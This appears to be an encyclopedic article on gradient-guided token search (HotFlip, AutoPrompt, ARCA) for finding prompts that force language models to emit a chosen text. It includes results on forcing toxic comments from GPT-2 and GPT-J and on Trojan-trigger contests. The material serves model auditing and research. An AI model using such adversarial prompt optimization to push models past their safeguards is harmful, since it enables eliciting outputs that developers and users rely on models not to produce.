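# Gradient-guided token search for prompts that force a language model to produce a given text

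## What it means to force a language model to produce a given text

Gradient-guided token search is a family of algorithms that look for an input, or prompt, that makes a language model produce a text chosen beforehand. Researchers use these algorithms to audit models for unwanted outputs, to test whether a model has memorized parts of its training data, and to reconstruct prompts they cannot see. The algorithms need the model's weights because they use derivatives computed through the network.

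Searching for a prompt that forces a language model to produce a given text is a special case of text-trigger optimization. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) defines this as the search for a short text that minimizes a measurable loss when placed at a chosen position in one or more inputs. The loss may concern a classifier's label or the activity inside a network. In the case treated here, the short text is the whole input, and the loss measures how improbable the given output is.

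### From tokens to a completion

A language model processes text as tokens, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can take as input or produce. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which many of the experiments in this field use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model stores an embedding, the vector that represents the token at the input. The network turns a sequence of embeddings into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

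Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, appends it to the sequence, runs the network again and repeats. It involves no chance, so a prompt always has the same completion. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, accordingly treat the model as a function f that maps a prompt x of m tokens to an output of n tokens. Given a target o, the task is to find an x with

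f(x) = o.

A prompt that satisfies this equation token for token achieves an exact match.

Such a prompt may not exist. Each prompt has only one greedy completion, so GPT-2's three-token prompts can produce at most one in 2.5 billion of the possible five-token targets. Longer prompts remove that limit, but the model may still never rank the target's tokens first. In *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, He and Glass (2018) studied a network small enough to test on every possible input. It read six characters from a vocabulary of 33 and output a word, and they ran all 33^6 inputs, about 1.29 billion, through two versions of it. The inputs produced 22.3 per cent of the 10,000 words in the training vocabulary in one version and 9.1 per cent in the other. No input produced any of 18,000 strings made of repeated letter patterns or any of 500 malicious phrases.

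With a real vocabulary, trying every possible prompt is infeasible even for short prompts. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives 50,257^5, or about 3.2 × 10^23, possible five-token prompts. Testing a million per second would take about ten billion years.

### The target loss

Exact match is a poor guide for any search more sophisticated than enumeration. Its value is either yes or no, and nearly every prompt gets a no, so a failed attempt doesn't help locate a better one. It also has no useful derivative, because greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token at each step, and as the input changes gradually, that token stays the same until it abruptly switches to another.

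Jones and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a quantity that varies smoothly, the probability that the model gives the target after the prompt. By the chain rule of probability this is a product with one factor per target token:

p(o | x) = p(o₁ | x) · p(o₂ | x, o₁) · … · p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

The target loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum:

L(x) = −log p(o₁ | x) − log p(o₂ | x, o₁) − … − log p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)

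Each term takes the target's earlier tokens as given, even where the model would have generated different ones. One forward pass (a single run of the network) over the prompt followed by the target therefore yields all n terms. A loss of 0 would mean that the model assigns the target a probability of 1.

If p(o | x) is greater than 0.5, which means a loss below about 0.693 with natural logarithms, greedy decoding produces the target exactly. None of the n factors exceeds 1, so each is at least as large as their product and therefore greater than 0.5. The first target token, o₁, then has more than half of the probability at its position, so greedy decoding picks it. The second factor is the probability of o₂ given the prompt followed by o₁, so greedy decoding picks o₂ next, and the same argument applies to every remaining token. Jones and colleagues state the condition as a probability of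 at least 0.5, which is also correct. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so no single rival can have the entire other half.

The converse does not hold, because greedy decoding only needs each target token to be the most likely at its position, and a token can be the most likely with a probability far below 0.5. For example, suppose a target has three tokens, each with probability 0.4, and no rival token has more than 0.3. The target's probability is then 0.064 and its loss is about 2.75, but greedy decoding still produces it exactly. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the completion often equalled the target even when the target's probability was much smaller than 0.5.

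Loss and exact match can even rank two prompts in opposite orders. Suppose another prompt gives the same three tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.45, but another token has a probability of 0.5 at the last position. The product is now about 0.41 and the loss only 0.90, far better than before, but greedy decoding picks the other token and misses the target. Raising the probability of tokens that already rank first still lowers the summed loss, even when a single lower-ranked token is all that prevents an exact match.

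Some searches alter the loss for this reason. He and Glass multiply a token's loss term by a small constant once that token ranks first, so that the remaining tokens dominate the loss. In a comment on *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, competitors described using the mellowmax, a smooth approximation of the maximum that gives more weight to the target tokens with the highest loss. They tried to force 80 strings from four starting prompts each, with at most 50 iterations of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient, a search method from 2023). The share of successful runs rose from under one in eight with the ordinary loss to over one in five with the mellowmax. They cautioned that the organizers had trained the contest's model to resist searches that used the ordinary loss, so any unusual loss might have had an advantage.

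### Estimating the effect of a token swap

A smooth loss has a gradient, but a prompt cannot follow it in small steps because there is no token one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". One method lets the input vectors move freely and rounds them to real tokens at the end, a step called projection. This can fail badly. In a trial by He and Glass, freely moving vectors forced 63.4 per cent of a list of ordinary replies, but after rounding they forced none. The alternative is to keep to real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to guess which swap would help.

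*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to mislead a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into categories. In one example, changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", moved a story about Soweto from World, at 57 per cent confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95 per cent.

The method starts by representing the current token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for that token. Only one-hot vectors represent tokens, but the network can compute with other values too, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry is well defined. The derivatives for one prompt position make up the token gradient. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is the derivative at b minus the derivative at a.

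The same estimate has a geometric form. Let e_current be the embedding at one position, with all other positions fixed, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. For a replacement v with embedding e_v, the first-order Taylor approximation is

L(e_v) ≈ L(e_current) + (e_v − e_current)·g,

and the estimated change is therefore (e_v − e_current)·g. The two forms agree because a token's embedding is the embedding table multiplied by its one-hot vector, so that the entry of the token gradient for v is simply e_v·g. Within one position the term e_current·g is the same for every replacement and does not affect the ranking. It does matter in a comparison of swaps at different positions.

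The estimate is valuable because it takes little computation. A five-token GPT-2 prompt has 251,280 neighbours that differ from it in one token, and comparing them exactly would take a forward pass for each. The estimate takes one forward pass, one backward pass (which computes the gradient) and then only multiplication. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the general saving for a search that keeps the b best versions of a text of length L at each step and makes r changes in all, with an alphabet of |V| characters. The number of queries to the model grows as b·r with the gradient, compared with b·r·L·|V| with exact losses. Their search recomputes the gradient after every swap because the old gradient was computed for the previous text.

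By changing up to 10 per cent of the characters, this search misled the news classifier on more than 90 per cent of the test stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with a confidence of 0.9. That is a much easier task than forcing a text, because any of three wrong categories would do, whereas a target of n tokens requires one particular output out of |V|^n. Prompt searches still use HotFlip's estimate of how a swap changes the loss, but they look for the swap that lowers the loss most instead of the one that raises it most. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also applies the estimate to a model's written reasoning, to pick the token swaps that would most harm a second model trained on that text.

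A small example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate works and where it goes wrong. Suppose the current embedding is (1, 0), the gradient is (0.5, −1) and the current loss is 4. Tokens A, B and C are the possible replacements. Token A has embedding (0, 1), so its difference from the current embedding is (−1, 1), and the product of that difference with the gradient is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The products for tokens B and C come from the same calculation.

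| Replacement | Embedding | Difference | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| B | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| C | (3, 0) | (2, 0) | +1 | 5 | 6.6 |

B is the best choice according to the estimate, which assumes that the loss has a constant slope. Suppose instead that the loss curves upward, so that each swap adds another 0.4 times the squared distance between the old and new embeddings. This adds 0.8 for A and 1.6 for B and C, giving the true losses in the last column. A is now better than B. The estimate correctly identified A and B as helpful and C as a bad choice, but ranked A and B in the wrong order. In a real model, embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and lie far apart, and the loss depends on them in a much more complicated way than in this example.

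Searches of this kind therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidate prompts, then compute each candidate's true loss with a forward pass. He and Glass check the 100 best-ranked words at a position, and Jones and colleagues check 32 tokens, as many as fitted into memory. These checks are needed because the gradient is unreliable. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, call it "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap. In the version of GCG they describe, 512 candidates go through the network at every step, and checking them takes up most of the running time.

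Even with the checks, a search can miss a prompt that exists. He and Glass measured how often this happens by using 500 replies that their model had already given to real inputs as targets, so each target had a prompt. The models were small recurrent networks trained on technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The search changed one word at a time and kept the rest fixed (a coordinate search). It found a prompt for 65 per cent of the replies in one model and 82.8 per cent in the other. When a search fails on a target that may not have a prompt, the failure alone does not show whether the model cannot produce the text or the search missed a prompt.

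### Four measures of success

Exact match under greedy decoding is the strictest and most reproducible test of a found prompt, but many deployed systems sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability. For these systems, the target's probability matters more than whether each of its tokens is the most likely at its step, and that probability can be very low even when every token is.

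In the same study by He and Glass, the success rate of one search method on one model depended heavily on the definition of success. The main targets were 1,000 short malicious sentences, and for the Ubuntu models the search found no prompt that produced any of them under greedy decoding. He and Glass then counted a success if the target's average log-probability per word was at least as high as that of an ordinary reply in the test data. By this definition, the success rate for the better of the two models was 57.7 per cent. It was 16.7 per cent when every word of the target had to reach that threshold.

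The larger figures need careful interpretation. An average reply in those data had a perplexity of about 51 (perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model), which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 51 per word. A six-token target that only just passes the average test has a probability of about one in 17 billion. This is as likely as a typical human reply of that length, and nobody would expect sampling to produce either one.

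The natural measure of success under sampling is the probability of getting the target within a stated number of draws. If one draw yields it with probability q, then k independent draws yield it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example in which a model received the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding matched the next 36 tokens. The passage's next token then ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the continuation never returned to the passage. The prompt therefore failed the exact-match test. Yet sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the passage with probability 16.2 per cent, so a user would need about six attempts on average, and ten attempts would produce it at least once 83 per cent of the time.

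Greedy decoding can go wrong in this way because it picks the most probable token at each step. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that this token may lead into a sequence that is improbable as a whole. Testing by sampling has the drawback that the result depends on the settings. Changing the temperature (a parameter that flattens or sharpens the probabilities) changes q but does not affect greedy decoding.

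The remaining measure, exact recovery, is whether the found prompt is identical to the one that originally produced the target. Many prompts can produce the same completion, so an exact match is no evidence of exact recovery. The contest described in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* required competitors to find inputs that triggered a behaviour planted in a model and, separately, to identify the exact inputs the organizers had used to plant it. Two working prompts can look very different. The optimized prompts in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) contain many tokens that look garbled, yet replacing a single token did more damage on average in these prompts than in the natural ones. Exact recovery does not imply an exact match either, because if the original text was sampled, the original prompt may well fail to reproduce it under greedy decoding.

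### Copying, and what auditors want

An easy way to make a language model produce a text is to put that text in the prompt. Models readily continue a repetition, so a prompt that contains the target several times will often yield it again. The match is genuine, but it shows only that the model can repeat. A test of what the model associates with a name, or of what it retains from training, therefore has to rule out copying. Jones and colleagues do this by requiring that the prompt and the target have no token in common. The rule is simple to enforce, but a near copy can still pass because a vocabulary like GPT-2's has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. There is less reason to forbid copying when the only question is whether any prompt can force the string.

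Auditors search for prompts because the failures that worry them are often rare and hard to guess. Jones and colleagues argue that some harmful behaviours hardly occur in the training data, and that the inputs that trigger them may be too counterintuitive for a person to write by hand. To run a search, an auditor only has to specify the output that should not appear. A search can also find ordinary errors. When Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that GPT-2 completes with the names of United States senators, one result was a misspelt "Florida governor", which the model completed with "Rick Scott", a former governor by the time of the audit.

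Such a finding matters more if a user might plausibly type the prompt. He and Glass therefore added the prompt's improbability to the loss and required the prompt to be about as probable, per word, as an average sentence in the test data. With this constraint, the success rate on malicious sentences in the better Ubuntu model fell from 57.7 to 49.2 per cent by the average measure, and from 16.7 to 10.2 per cent when every word had to pass. The prompts also became noticeably more grammatical, which makes them more alarming to an auditor because a user could come up with them by accident.

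## AutoPrompt and single-word targets

The simplest target is one token long. The target loss then has a single term, and a prompt succeeds if the model ranks that token above all others. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used gradient-guided search on such targets to measure which facts a model had picked up in training. Its targets were therefore correct answers, such as a person's city of birth.

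AutoPrompt used BERT and RoBERTa, two masked language models from 2018 and 2019. A masked model takes a text in which a placeholder token hides a word, and uses the text on both sides to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden word. To test BERT on a fact, a researcher can enter "Dante was born in ___" and see which token ranks first. GPT-2 and other left-to-right models predict each token only from the ones before it.

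### The LAMA benchmark

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a benchmark called LAMA. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. The part that matters here has 34,039 facts from 41 relations, with one hand-written template per relation. Petroni and colleagues allowed only single-token objects, because longer answers would have required choosing decoding settings, which would have affected the scores.

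The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million parameters, ranked the correct object first for 31.1 per cent of the facts. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent. Petroni and colleagues regarded BERT's score as a lower bound on the factual knowledge stored in the model, since a different wording might retrieve facts that their templates missed.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise this bound with better-worded prompts. They collected phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. Using the best single prompt for each relation raised the score to 34.1 per cent, and using weighted combinations of prompts raised it to 39.6 per cent.

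### The search

AutoPrompt uses an algorithm to choose the prompt's wording. Its forerunner is the method in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). A universal trigger is a short token sequence that pushes a model towards the same output whatever input it is added to. In one experiment, adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The search starts with a filler word such as "the" repeated several times. It uses HotFlip's gradient estimate, averaged over a batch of inputs, to shortlist replacements for each trigger position. Beam search then goes through the positions from left to right, keeping the few versions of the trigger with the lowest loss on the batch.

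Shin and colleagues kept the universal trigger method's shared trigger and averaged gradient, but their trigger has to bring out a different correct answer for each subject instead of driving every input to one wrong label. They also replaced the beam search with a coordinate search.

An AutoPrompt prompt for a fact consists of the subject's name, a fixed number of trigger tokens and the blank. All facts of a relation share the same trigger t. For a set D of training facts, each with a subject s and an object o, the search tries to minimize the average target loss:

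L(t) = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(o | s, t)

The sum runs over all facts in D. At the start, every trigger position holds the placeholder token. One iteration then has five steps:

1. Choose a trigger position. Shin and colleagues give no rule for this choice.
2. Run the model on a batch of training facts and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the embedding at that position.
3. Multiply the gradient by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
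4. Try each of these k candidates in the prompt and compute its true loss on a separate batch of facts.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest true loss.

After each iteration, the search also tests the prompt on another set of facts, and at the end it returns the prompt that did best on them. Most of the computation goes into checking the candidates, which takes k forward passes. In a related experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100 along with several trigger lengths and other settings. The runs took two days in total on eight graphics cards.

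### Results on LAMA

For the fact-retrieval experiment, Shin and colleagues gathered up to 1,000 facts per relation that were not in LAMA's test set. They used 80 per cent for the search and 20 per cent to select prompts. The triggers had five or seven tokens. To keep common answers out of the prompt, they excluded proper nouns and every token that was the object of a training fact.

They also tested on facts held out from their own collection, which therefore had the same distribution as the training facts. The table gives the percentage of facts for which BERT ranked the correct object first or among the top ten.

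| Prompts | LAMA, first | LAMA, top ten | Second test, first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | 59.5 | 26.4 |
| Mined or paraphrased, one per relation | 34.1 | 62.0 | 31.2 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.9 | 72.2 | 45.4 |
| AutoPrompt, 7 tokens | 43.3 | 73.9 | 45.6 |

A single AutoPrompt trigger per relation did better than the combinations of prompts that Jiang and colleagues used, and adding two tokens to the trigger made little difference. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

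The gains varied widely between relations. For places of birth, where "was born in" is an obvious wording, AutoPrompt scored 19.9 per cent and the hand-written template 21.1. For the position an athlete plays, the score rose from 0.5 to 41.7 per cent. The hand-written template was "plays in ___ position", and the search replaced it with "played colors skier ↔ defensive ___". Shin and colleagues noted that the prompts for this relation, though ungrammatical, contain words related to sport.

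AutoPrompt's search may have picked up some properties of its training data. Its lead over the hand-written templates is about 12 points on LAMA but 19 on facts with the same distribution as that data (last column of the table).

### Knowledge or a good guess

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) investigated this possibility. Earlier work had assumed that a prompt could not learn the answers to test facts from other facts. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence, for example, does not help determine where John Donne was born. But some answers are much more common than others in the collections of facts. French is the answer for 60 per cent of the native-language facts, and Antarctica for 72 per cent of the continent facts. A trigger can therefore lower its average loss by making the most common answer more likely for every subject, as well as by indicating the relation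 more clearly.

Zhong and colleagues first measured how many of the facts in LAMA could be guessed without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts was correct for 17.3 per cent of them. A naive Bayes classifier, which also uses the words in the subject's name, was correct for 24.6 per cent. It learned, for instance, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

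Zhong and colleagues then ran prompt searches on networks that could not contain any facts. The first was a copy of BERT's architecture with random parameters. AutoPrompt scored zero on it, but a soft prompt optimized with their own method, OptiPrompt, got 19.9 per cent of the facts right on the same kind of network, in a slightly reduced test set. A random network is hard to search, so AutoPrompt's zero may only reflect a weak search and does not rule out that its prompts can supply facts themselves.

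As an easier control, they randomized BERT's token embeddings and left the other layers unchanged. AutoPrompt then answered 57.5 per cent of the continent facts and 26.5 per cent of the native-language facts correctly. In both relations, every correct answer was the most common one in the training data.

With the real BERT too, AutoPrompt's triggers for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One of these triggers, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", was meant to elicit the office a person had held, but BERT filled the blank with "bishop" for every person in the test. The ban on answer words kept "bishop" out of the prompt, but not related words such as "consecrated".

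One of the six relations is the position an athlete plays, and the usual answer was "midfielder". On the random network, a soft prompt also scored 41.7 per cent for this relation, and all its correct answers were "midfielder". AutoPrompt's gain on this relation therefore needed no knowledge of any athlete. Shin and colleagues had warned that, with unbalanced training data, their prompts often just raise the probability of the most common label.

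Even an ordinary rewording can have this effect. BERT completed "has the position of ___" with "bishop" for 9.5 per cent of the subjects. With one of the prompts from Jiang and colleagues, which added only the word "a" before the blank, it did so for 50.9 per cent. Bishops actually made up 27.3 per cent of the subjects.

### What remains of the claim

To separate guesses from recall, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA in two. They classed a fact as easy if at least one of three models trained on the training facts could predict it. These models were the naive Bayes classifier, BERT with its embeddings randomized before training, and BERT with all its parameters randomized before training. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. They tested the five-token AutoPrompt triggers that Shin and colleagues had released and got a slightly lower overall score than originally reported, probably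 because the vocabularies differed.

| Prompts | Easy | Hard | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. The split is imperfect, since BERT may have stored many of the easy facts, and some hard facts may follow patterns that the three models missed. Still, these results give little support to the idea that the search uncovered much hidden knowledge.

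Although the average on the hard facts is small, AutoPrompt did improve the results for some relations. The hand-written template for citizenship, "is ___ citizen", never produced a correct answer. AutoPrompt got 43.1 per cent of the hard facts in this relation right, so BERT had information that the template did not retrieve. A clearer wording would have recovered much of it, though, because the mined and paraphrased prompts scored 31.9 per cent. For the relation "capital of", the search lowered the score on hard facts from 73.7 to 56.0 per cent.

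AutoPrompt was therefore a better way to get correct answers out of BERT, but its score is not a lower bound on BERT's knowledge, because the trigger contributes information of its own.

Later work largely gave up searching for prompts to measure knowledge. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls this aim "somewhat obsolete" because newer models respond well to ordinary language. Researchers now vary the wording instead. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests each fact with many prompts and finds that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in at least one context, but as known only if the model can still recall it when the question is rephrased or reversed. One of its tests gives the model the source text up to the answer. Recall in this test is better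 evidence that the model stores the fact than recall with an optimized trigger, because nobody adjusted the source text to make the answer more likely.

### From one token to a string

Shin and colleagues note that AutoPrompt also works with left-to-right models if the blank comes at the end of the prompt. No other change is necessary for a one-token target, but a target of several tokens requires further changes.

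Swapping a prompt token may make the first target token more likely but the third less likely, so the gradient and the candidate checks have to use the target loss summed over the whole string. The search succeeds only if the model's output matches the target exactly. Petroni and colleagues avoided longer answers because decoding them involves settings to adjust, but greedy decoding has none, so that reason doesn't apply here.

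The search must also drop the requirement that one trigger work for many inputs. Wallace and colleagues considered it impossible to force one specific text from a strong language model regardless of the user's input, because the model will continue whatever the user wrote, so they settled for outputs with similar content. If the prompt doesn't have to include a user's input or a subject's name, the search can choose every token to produce a single target string.

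This freedom makes the objection of Zhong and colleagues more serious. AutoPrompt's triggers at least had to work on facts the search had not used. A prompt for one fixed string can't be tested this way, because the search uses the whole string from the start. An exact match therefore proves that the model can produce the string, but not that it learned the string in training.

Jones and colleagues adapted AutoPrompt to strings in this way and used it as a baseline for their own coordinate search.

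## ARCA and short fixed outputs from GPT-2 and GPT-J

Jones and colleagues released their coordinate search, ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent), in March 2023. "Ascent" refers to raising the target's log-probability, which is the same as lowering the target loss. "Autoregressive" refers to a term that matters only when the search may change the output as well as the prompt. With a fixed target, ARCA differs from AutoPrompt only in how it shortlists replacement tokens, so comparing the two shows the effect of that difference.

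This comparison used the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, released in 2021. Both were small even in 2023, since GPT-3 had reached 175 billion parameters in 2020, and neither was a chat model trained to refuse requests. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is to force a current model to produce a given text.

### Averaging gradients at random tokens

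AutoPrompt computes one gradient, at the token that currently fills the position. ARCA computes gradients at randomly chosen tokens and averages them. It starts from a prompt of random tokens and updates one position as follows:

1. Draw 32 tokens at random from the vocabulary.
2. Put each of them in the position in turn, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and compute the gradient of the target's log-probability with respect to the embedding there. The 32 versions of the prompt go through the network together as one batch.
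3. Average the 32 gradients.
4. Multiply the average by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the 32 tokens with the highest scores.
5. Compute the target's exact log-probability for each of these candidates and keep the best one.
6. Stop if greedy decoding now produces the target. Otherwise move to the next position.

The search gives up after 50 passes through the prompt. For an eight-token prompt, that means at most 400 updates and 12,800 candidates.

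The score in step 4 is HotFlip's first-order estimate, averaged over the random tokens. Let g(v) be the log-probability of the target with token v in the position, and let e_v be the embedding of v. Without the terms that are the same for every replacement, the score with k random tokens v₁, …, vₖ is

s(v) = e_v · (1/k) Σⱼ ∇g(vⱼ).

Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps because it makes the estimate less noisy and approximates the objective better over long distances. The gradient at the current token describes the objective only near that token, where there may be no other tokens, while the random tokens are spread across the region that contains the possible replacements.

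Suppose, for example, that each embedding is a single number and the current token is at 0, where the loss is 4. The loss falls by 1 for every unit to the right, except between −0.5 and 0.5, where it rises by 1 per unit. The gradient at the current token is +1, so the estimated loss is 0 for a token at −4 and 9 for a token at 5, but the true losses are 7 and 0. If the search instead averages the gradients at four random tokens, at −4, −1, 2 and 5, each gradient is −1, so the average is also −1 and the token at 5 correctly ranks first.

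Averaging the gradients can also give misleading scores. If the loss is lowest for tokens in the middle of the range, the gradients on either side have opposite signs and may cancel out. The score is still a linear function of the embedding, so it is always best for tokens that lie far out in one direction. ARCA therefore needs the exact check in step 5 as much as AutoPrompt does.

The random draw also gives ARCA a chance to escape from a prompt that no swap on its old shortlist would improve. When ARCA returns to a position, it draws new tokens and may get a different shortlist even if the prompt has not changed, whereas AutoPrompt would compute the same gradient and get the same shortlist. Part of ARCA's advantage may come from these fresh attempts rather than from a more accurate ranking.

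Averaging also takes more computation per update. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ARCA's 32 gradients and 32 checks are equivalent to 128 forward passes, while AutoPrompt's one gradient and 32 checks are equivalent to 35. Jones and colleagues gave both methods the same number of candidates and iterations, so ARCA had a larger computing budget. It still finished much sooner than AutoPrompt, presumably because it needed fewer updates to find a prompt.

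*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes ARCA as one method for finding triggers planted in a model. Ben-Tov and Sharif's version of ARCA also averages over 32 random tokens, but checks 512 candidates at each step.

### Toxic comments as targets

For their main test, Jones and colleagues used short texts that a developer would not want a model to produce. They took these from CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Out of 1.8 million comments, they kept those that at least half of the raters considered toxic and grouped them by length. This gave 68 targets of one token, 332 of two tokens and 592 of three.

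They tried to force each target with prompts of every length from two to eight tokens. For each target and prompt length, they ran ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA five times with different random seeds, for a total of 34,720 runs per method on each model. GBDA adjusts a probability for every token at every position instead of swapping tokens. To keep its computation comparable to that of the other methods, each GBDA run consisted of eight parallel searches from different starting points.

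Jones and colleagues excluded most near copies of target tokens from the prompt, as well as exact ones. Ignoring capitals and spaces, they ruled out any prompt token of more than three characters that matched the start of a target token, or that started with all but the last character of one. For example, if a target contained "governor", the prompt could contain neither "Govern" nor "governors". For very short tokens, they ruled out only exact copies.

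ARCA nearly always had the highest success rate on both models, and its relative lead was largest on the longer targets. GBDA succeeded in less than 1 per cent of runs on three-token targets with GPT-2, and it found almost no prompts for GPT-J. The autoregressive term has no effect when the output is fixed, so Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt to the averaging.

Every method failed more than half the time on three-token targets. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) reports that ARCA succeeded in forcing toxic text from GPT-2 less than 40 per cent of the time, even though the search controlled every token of the prompt.

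ARCA took between 1.9 and 11.5 seconds on average to find a working prompt on a single graphics card, depending on the length of the target, and never ran for more than a minute. GBDA took about 20 seconds regardless of the length.

### The normalized success rate

Some failures may have been unavoidable because no prompt of the permitted length could produce the target. Jones and colleagues therefore also computed a normalized success rate, which counts only the targets that at least one run of any method produced. For three-token targets on GPT-2, averaged over all prompt lengths, this rate was 58 per cent for ARCA, 29 per cent for AutoPrompt and 4 per cent for GBDA.

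The normalized rate is fairer than the plain one if every excluded target is unreachable. But the experiment cannot distinguish unreachable targets from reachable ones that all three methods missed, so the normalized rate excludes both. This raises every method's score. A method's true success rate on reachable targets therefore lies between its plain rate and its normalized rate.

The normalized rate can be much higher than the true success rate. Suppose every target is reachable and a method, tested alone, succeeds in 10 per cent of its runs on each target. With five runs per target, it will reach about 41 per cent of the targets at least once. The normalized rate excludes the other 59 per cent, so it comes to about 24 per cent. In such a test the normalized rate could never fall below 20 per cent, however weak the method, because every target counted has at least one success in five runs.

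The normalized rate also depends on which methods were compared. A stronger fourth method would probably have reached more of the targets, lowering ARCA's normalized rate without any change in ARCA. The rate is therefore unsuitable for comparing results from different studies. It is a sound way to compare the three methods within this experiment because the same targets count for all of them, so ARCA's score of twice AutoPrompt's is a real difference.

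Carlini and colleagues avoided the problem by using targets they knew to be reachable. They tried large numbers of token sequences on GPT-2 by brute force until some produced a rare output, then tested whether a search could find a sequence of the same length that also produced it. ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these tests and GBDA 3.1 per cent. When the searches could choose ten times as many tokens, the rates rose to 30.6 and 9.5 per cent.

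These tests were harder than the one with toxic comments because fixed text separated the searched tokens from the output. The percentages therefore do not apply directly to that test, but they make it likely that some of the targets Jones and colleagues excluded did have a prompt that would produce them. They list certifying that no failure exists among the problems they left unsolved.

### Names of senators

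In a second test, Jones and colleagues used the names of the 100 United States senators in office in October 2022 as targets. Names are more useful than insults to an auditor because the auditor can check whether the prompt fits the person. The researchers ran the test once with all tokens allowed and once with only lowercase tokens, because many of the meaningless prompts were lists of capitalized words. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, averaged over prompt lengths and five seeds.

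| Model and permitted tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all tokens | 72 | 58 |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55 | 30 |
| GPT-J, all tokens | 58 | 50 |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41 | 26 |

GBDA never exceeded 5 per cent. Under the lowercase rule, ARCA fell 17 points on each model, while AutoPrompt fell 28 points on GPT-2 and 24 on GPT-J, so ARCA's lead grew when fewer prompts were available. Both methods did worse on GPT-J than on the smaller GPT-2.

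Some prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with "John Cornyn", who represents Texas, and "Kansas Treasurer" with "John Kennedy", a former treasurer of Louisiana. Other completions were out of date. "Obama challenger" led to "Mitt Romney", and "football Cincinnati coach" to "Tommy Tuberville", who had left that job years before he entered the Senate. Jones and colleagues also listed associations that could offend, such as "billionaire Senator" followed by "Bernie Sanders".

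GPT-2 does produce each of these completions, but they do not measure how well it matches senators to states. The search starts from a name and changes the prompt until the model outputs that name, so it may return the wrong state even if the right one would also have worked. An auditor could measure this better by putting each of the fifty states into the same phrase and counting the errors.

GPT-2 continues text, so the outdated completions may also be plausible continuations of older writing. For example, "Obama challenger Mitt Romney" is a natural phrase in a 2012 news report. Such a completion shows that the model has learned an association from older text. It would mislead a user who took it as an answer about the present, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same answer to a full question that included a date.

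### Making the prompts readable

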